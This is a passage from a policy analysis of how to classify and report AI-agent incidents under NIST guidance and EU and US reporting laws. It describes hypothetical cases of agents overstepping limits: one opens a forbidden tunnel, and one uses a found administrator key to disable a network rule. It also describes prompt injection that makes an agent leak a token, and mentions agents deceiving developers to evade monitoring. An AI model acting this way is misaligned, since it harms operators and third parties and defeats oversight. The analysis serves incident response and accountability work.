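In the second, an adversary has hidden an instruction in the repository telling the agent to send an access token to a particular address, and the agent sends it. The adversary directed the action, so this is a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident. The National Law Review sums up the test as whether "the agent itself departed from its mandate", but that test would wrongly classify this case as a control incident, because the agent departed from the operator's mandate when it followed the adversary's instruction.

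The third case is harder. The adversary plants text telling the agent only to upload a log file. When a network rule blocks the upload, the agent finds an administrator's key in a settings file, uses it to switch off the rule, and uploads the log. The adversary never mentioned the key or the rule.

It makes more sense to judge each of the agent's actions separately. The adversary told the agent to upload the data but not to use the key. If an instruction covered everything an agent did to carry it out, the adversary would have directed all of it and there would be no control incident. By the same reasoning, the first case would not be a control incident either, because the agent opened its tunnel to do what the operator had asked. Almost nothing would then meet the definition, since agents that break limits are often still trying to finish an assigned task.

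| Case | Who directed the actions | Control incident | Incident under § 3552 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel opened to repair a test | Nobody | Yes, if significant | Yes |
| Token sent as the planted text asked | An adversary | No | Yes |
| Log uploaded after switching off a rule | An adversary for the upload, nobody for the rest | Probably, for the later steps | Yes |

As with other combined causes, the company should record both the planted text and the agent's own steps. An adversary could make it hard to tell which steps were the agent's own by writing "use any means necessary", which arguably directs whatever the agent does next.

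Messages between agents raise a similar difficulty. In the AI Security Institute's July test, one agent left instructions for later agents that neither the operator nor an outside attacker had written. The later agents' actions count as uninstructed unless an agent can itself be an "adversarial source", and whether it can is unclear from the published accounts of the definition.

"Uninstructed" is also a negative finding. To be certain of it, an investigator would have to rule out every possible adversary, including one who tampered with the model before the operator received it, and the records of a single run won't be enough to do that. In practice the label will mean that someone searched for an adversary and found none, so readers need to know how thorough the search was.

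### Objections from two security vendors

In a sponsored BleepingComputer article, an expert at BeyondTrust argues that the distinction is hard to apply. According to Lebanon24's Arabic summary of the article, *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, this is because the agent's intent is often unknown during the incident. The investigator does have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, so the first step is to find out whose credentials the agent used, before trying to explain what happened. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so it benefits if companies start there.

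The point about timing is right. The definition only requires an investigator to find out who directed the action, which isn't quite the same as establishing "intent". The harness may have recorded the planted text, but finding it can take days, and some operators will never find it.

Identity records won't resolve the matter either. The article's example is OpenCode, which told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside AI providers had been exposed. Some of them reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a single night. A provider's log would show which key was used, but not whether a thief or the customer's own agent was using it. BeyondTrust's research also found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to some 132,000 prompts. That is nearly ten commands per prompt, and if the agent works under its user's account, the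 log attributes all of them to the user.

The agencies could reply that responders don't have to apply the definition in the first hour. The document's response steps don't depend on it, so classification can wait for the investigation. This answers the objection for containment but not for early reports, which a company may have to write with very little evidence.

The other critic is a co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells threat detection and incident response for cloud services. In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, he cites roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October, and puts his own count at more than 80. About half reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time, but the NIST document is written mainly for organisations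 that do.

He also objects that the monitoring practice lists the model, the harness, the host and the network, but not identity records such as login tokens and the permissions users grant to connected services. Those records matter because the agent doesn't write them. They can also disappear before a victim knows to look, since companies often keep them for 90 days and one of the victims he lists wasn't notified for 84 days.

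The complaint about victims is only partly fair. Under the practices, operators should notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. The practices don't include advice for the company being notified. That company can use ordinary intrusion guidance, and the Mitiga executive himself recommends reporting the event as a cybersecurity incident, because from the victim's side it is an intrusion. The complaint about identity is stronger, though the document covers credentials elsewhere and refers to separate federal guidance on protecting identity tokens.

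The agencies don't appear to have answered either critic directly. On 27 October NIST published ten design principles for agent identity. They include giving every agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and keeping a record of its actions that it can't alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* traces the project to a February concept paper, so it began long before the criticism. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

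### Where an undiagnosed case would go

NIST is deciding how to divide its general guidance. Its Internal Report 8621 summarises the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, and sets out next steps. These include a Part A of SP 800-61 for cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B for misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines. According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them.

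The split follows two categories that *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed at the workshop. In the first, "AI under attack", an adversary compromises the security of an AI system, for example through prompt injection. In the second, the use or failure of an AI system causes harm in some other way, for example through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means its developers didn't intend.

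A responder can't choose between them without a diagnosis, and some cases may fit neither. If the agent on the build server opens a forbidden tunnel by itself and nobody is hurt, there was no attack on the AI and no harm. The October definition would cover this case, as a control incident or a near-miss, but it applies mainly to training and evaluation.

NIST could put undiagnosed cases in Part A until the responder has good reason to discount an adversary. This would fit the statute and reflect the greater harm of missing an attack. But the cases might stay there. Once a security team has opened a case as an attack and restored the server, perhaps nobody will bother to reclassify it, and the official record would then overstate the number of attacks.

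A third category for incidents of undetermined cause seems better for record-keeping. Responders could start every agent case there and move it to Part A or Part B when the evidence justifies it. Without an expiry date or a named owner, the category would fill up with cases that somebody could have solved.

Forcing a choice between malfunction and hijacking would spoil the statistics, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose companies report 70 incidents in a year, of which 60 are malfunctions and 10 are hijackings, the same ratio as before. Also as before, investigators find 70% of hijackings when they search good records and 30% when they search poor ones, and in either case they mistake 2% of malfunctions for hijackings.

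| What companies record | Hijackings in the statistics |
|---|---|
| The likelier cause, without searching | 0 |
| The result of searching poor records | 4 |
| The result of searching good records | 8 |
| A probability for each case, added up | 10 |

If operators kept better logs, the number of recorded hijackings would double even if adversaries did nothing new. Recording the probability that each case was a hijacking gives the right total whether the logs are good or poor, provided the probabilities are honest and reasonably accurate. That is a lot to expect of companies with a stake in the answer.

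### What a report should contain

Pustozerova and colleagues have drawn up the most detailed list of what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Its 17 items cover the agent's messages and data, its tools and permissions, and any other agents it worked with.

The paper draws on 23 experts, who appear to be all the named authors except the two editorial authors who compiled the text. Each expert contributed in their own field, and authorship doesn't imply agreement with every part. The paper describes no questionnaire or vote, so it doesn't show how many of them would support any single item. The list is best read as informed proposals from specialists at organisations such as Microsoft, IBM and Snyk. McGregor is one of the authors.

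Some of the items would help much more than others to separate the four causes of an alert.

| Item in the report | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Origin and version of outside data | Whether someone planted or altered a text the agent read |
| Everything the agent read and wrote, including memory | Whether a false entry from an earlier run influenced this one |
| Chain of delegation | Whether the task came from the operator, another agent or a stolen account |
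| Agent identity and authentication tokens | Whether the agent or someone else used the credential |
| Tools called, with arguments and responses | Whether a tool malfunctioned or the agent misused it |
| Autonomy allowed and autonomy exercised | Whether a person approved the step |

Companies probably lack the chain of delegation more often than any other item. If an agent receives a task from a second agent, which received it from an employee, a report that names only the employee omits two places where the instruction could have changed. Pustozerova and colleagues also want to know whether the agent was using the employee's permissions or its own.

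The paper covers security incidents and says that reports of them need more information about the attacker than accident reports do. It suggests that the description of the agent could also be used for incidents that an AI caused, and mentions OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents. That seems right, since a responder can record nearly all of the 17 items without knowing the cause. But the list has no place for the competing explanations or the investigators' confidence in each, both of which are needed in a disputed case.

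Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a much shorter report for near-misses, covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. A company could complete this report within a day, but the report would leave out most of what another investigator needs to check the diagnosis.

More detailed reports also carry risks, because the agent's messages may contain customer data or trade secrets, and an adversary might attack a company just to force it to publish them. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a company keeps from what it discloses. For standardised reports they prefer broad categories to free text, since a rare combination of details can identify the company. But a disputed cause is hard to record in broad categories, and a written explanation of the disagreement may be the most useful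 part of the report.

They point to aviation as a model. EU aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting and protect the person reporting from punishment, and the authorities remove identifying details. Similar protection could ease the liability problem that McGregor describes, but an AI developer whose agent has broken into another company may be easy to recognise even with those details removed.

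Two companies may also report the same event under different labels, the victim as an intrusion and the operator as a control incident. A database would then count it twice, with contradictory causes, unless the reports shared a reference number. Recording the number of runs would also help. McGregor compares this to measuring car accidents per mile travelled. One AI developer has disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, while the AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122. Without the number of runs, the developer's record would look only slightly better. The institute had deliberately relaxed its safeguards, so even these rates aren't directly comparable.

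### When the legal clock starts

Under most of the main reporting laws in the EU and the United States, a company can't wait until it knows the cause of an incident to report it. The deadline usually runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident or judges it serious enough to report.

| Law or rule | What starts the clock | First deadline | Must the company know the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
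| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours | No |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2), Article 23 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | No, but it must pass on a suspicion of malice |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A likely link between the AI system and serious harm | At once, and normally within 15 days of awareness | Only that the AI system was probably involved |
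| US Securities and Exchange Commission rule of 2023 | The company's decision that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days | No |
| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Sometimes |

The GDPR is the simplest to apply to a disputed case because its definition of a breach covers both accidental and unlawful disclosure. If the build server's agent sent out customers' personal data, the company has 72 hours to report the breach, whether or not an adversary directed the agent, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company can supply missing information later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

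NIS2, which applies to larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services, comes closest to requiring a diagnosis on the first day. The early warning must say, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act. Suspicion is a low standard, and a team that has found a planted instruction should probably say yes even if its engineers disagree. The final report, due within a month of the fuller 72-hour notification, must give the threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident, so the organisation can still be unsure at that point.

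The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on harm, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it does not cover a compromised agent that causes no such harm. The duty, set out in Article 73, has applied to providers of high-risk systems since 2 August 2026. However, the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028, so the duty's practical effect until then is unclear. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

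In the United States, the SEC rule gives a public company some flexibility, because the four days start when the company decides the incident is material, though it can't delay that decision unreasonably. The rule covers an "unauthorized occurrence", which can include an accident. A 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it occurred, but this takes effect only on the date CISA sets in its implementing rule. According to The Vanguard USA, a bill before the Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

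SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most advanced models, depends on the cause more than any other law in the table. One kind of critical safety incident under the law occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It isn't clear that the law applies if the model deceived the developer because an adversary's planted text told it to. A developer that hasn't determined the cause by the fifteenth day would be safer reporting the incident and saying that the cause is uncertain.

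Legally required reports are separate from voluntary ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal notification of an authority from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Under the October practices, operators should meet their legal duties first, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them. The company with the build server could describe the actions within days and send the explanation once its security team and engineers finish replaying the run.
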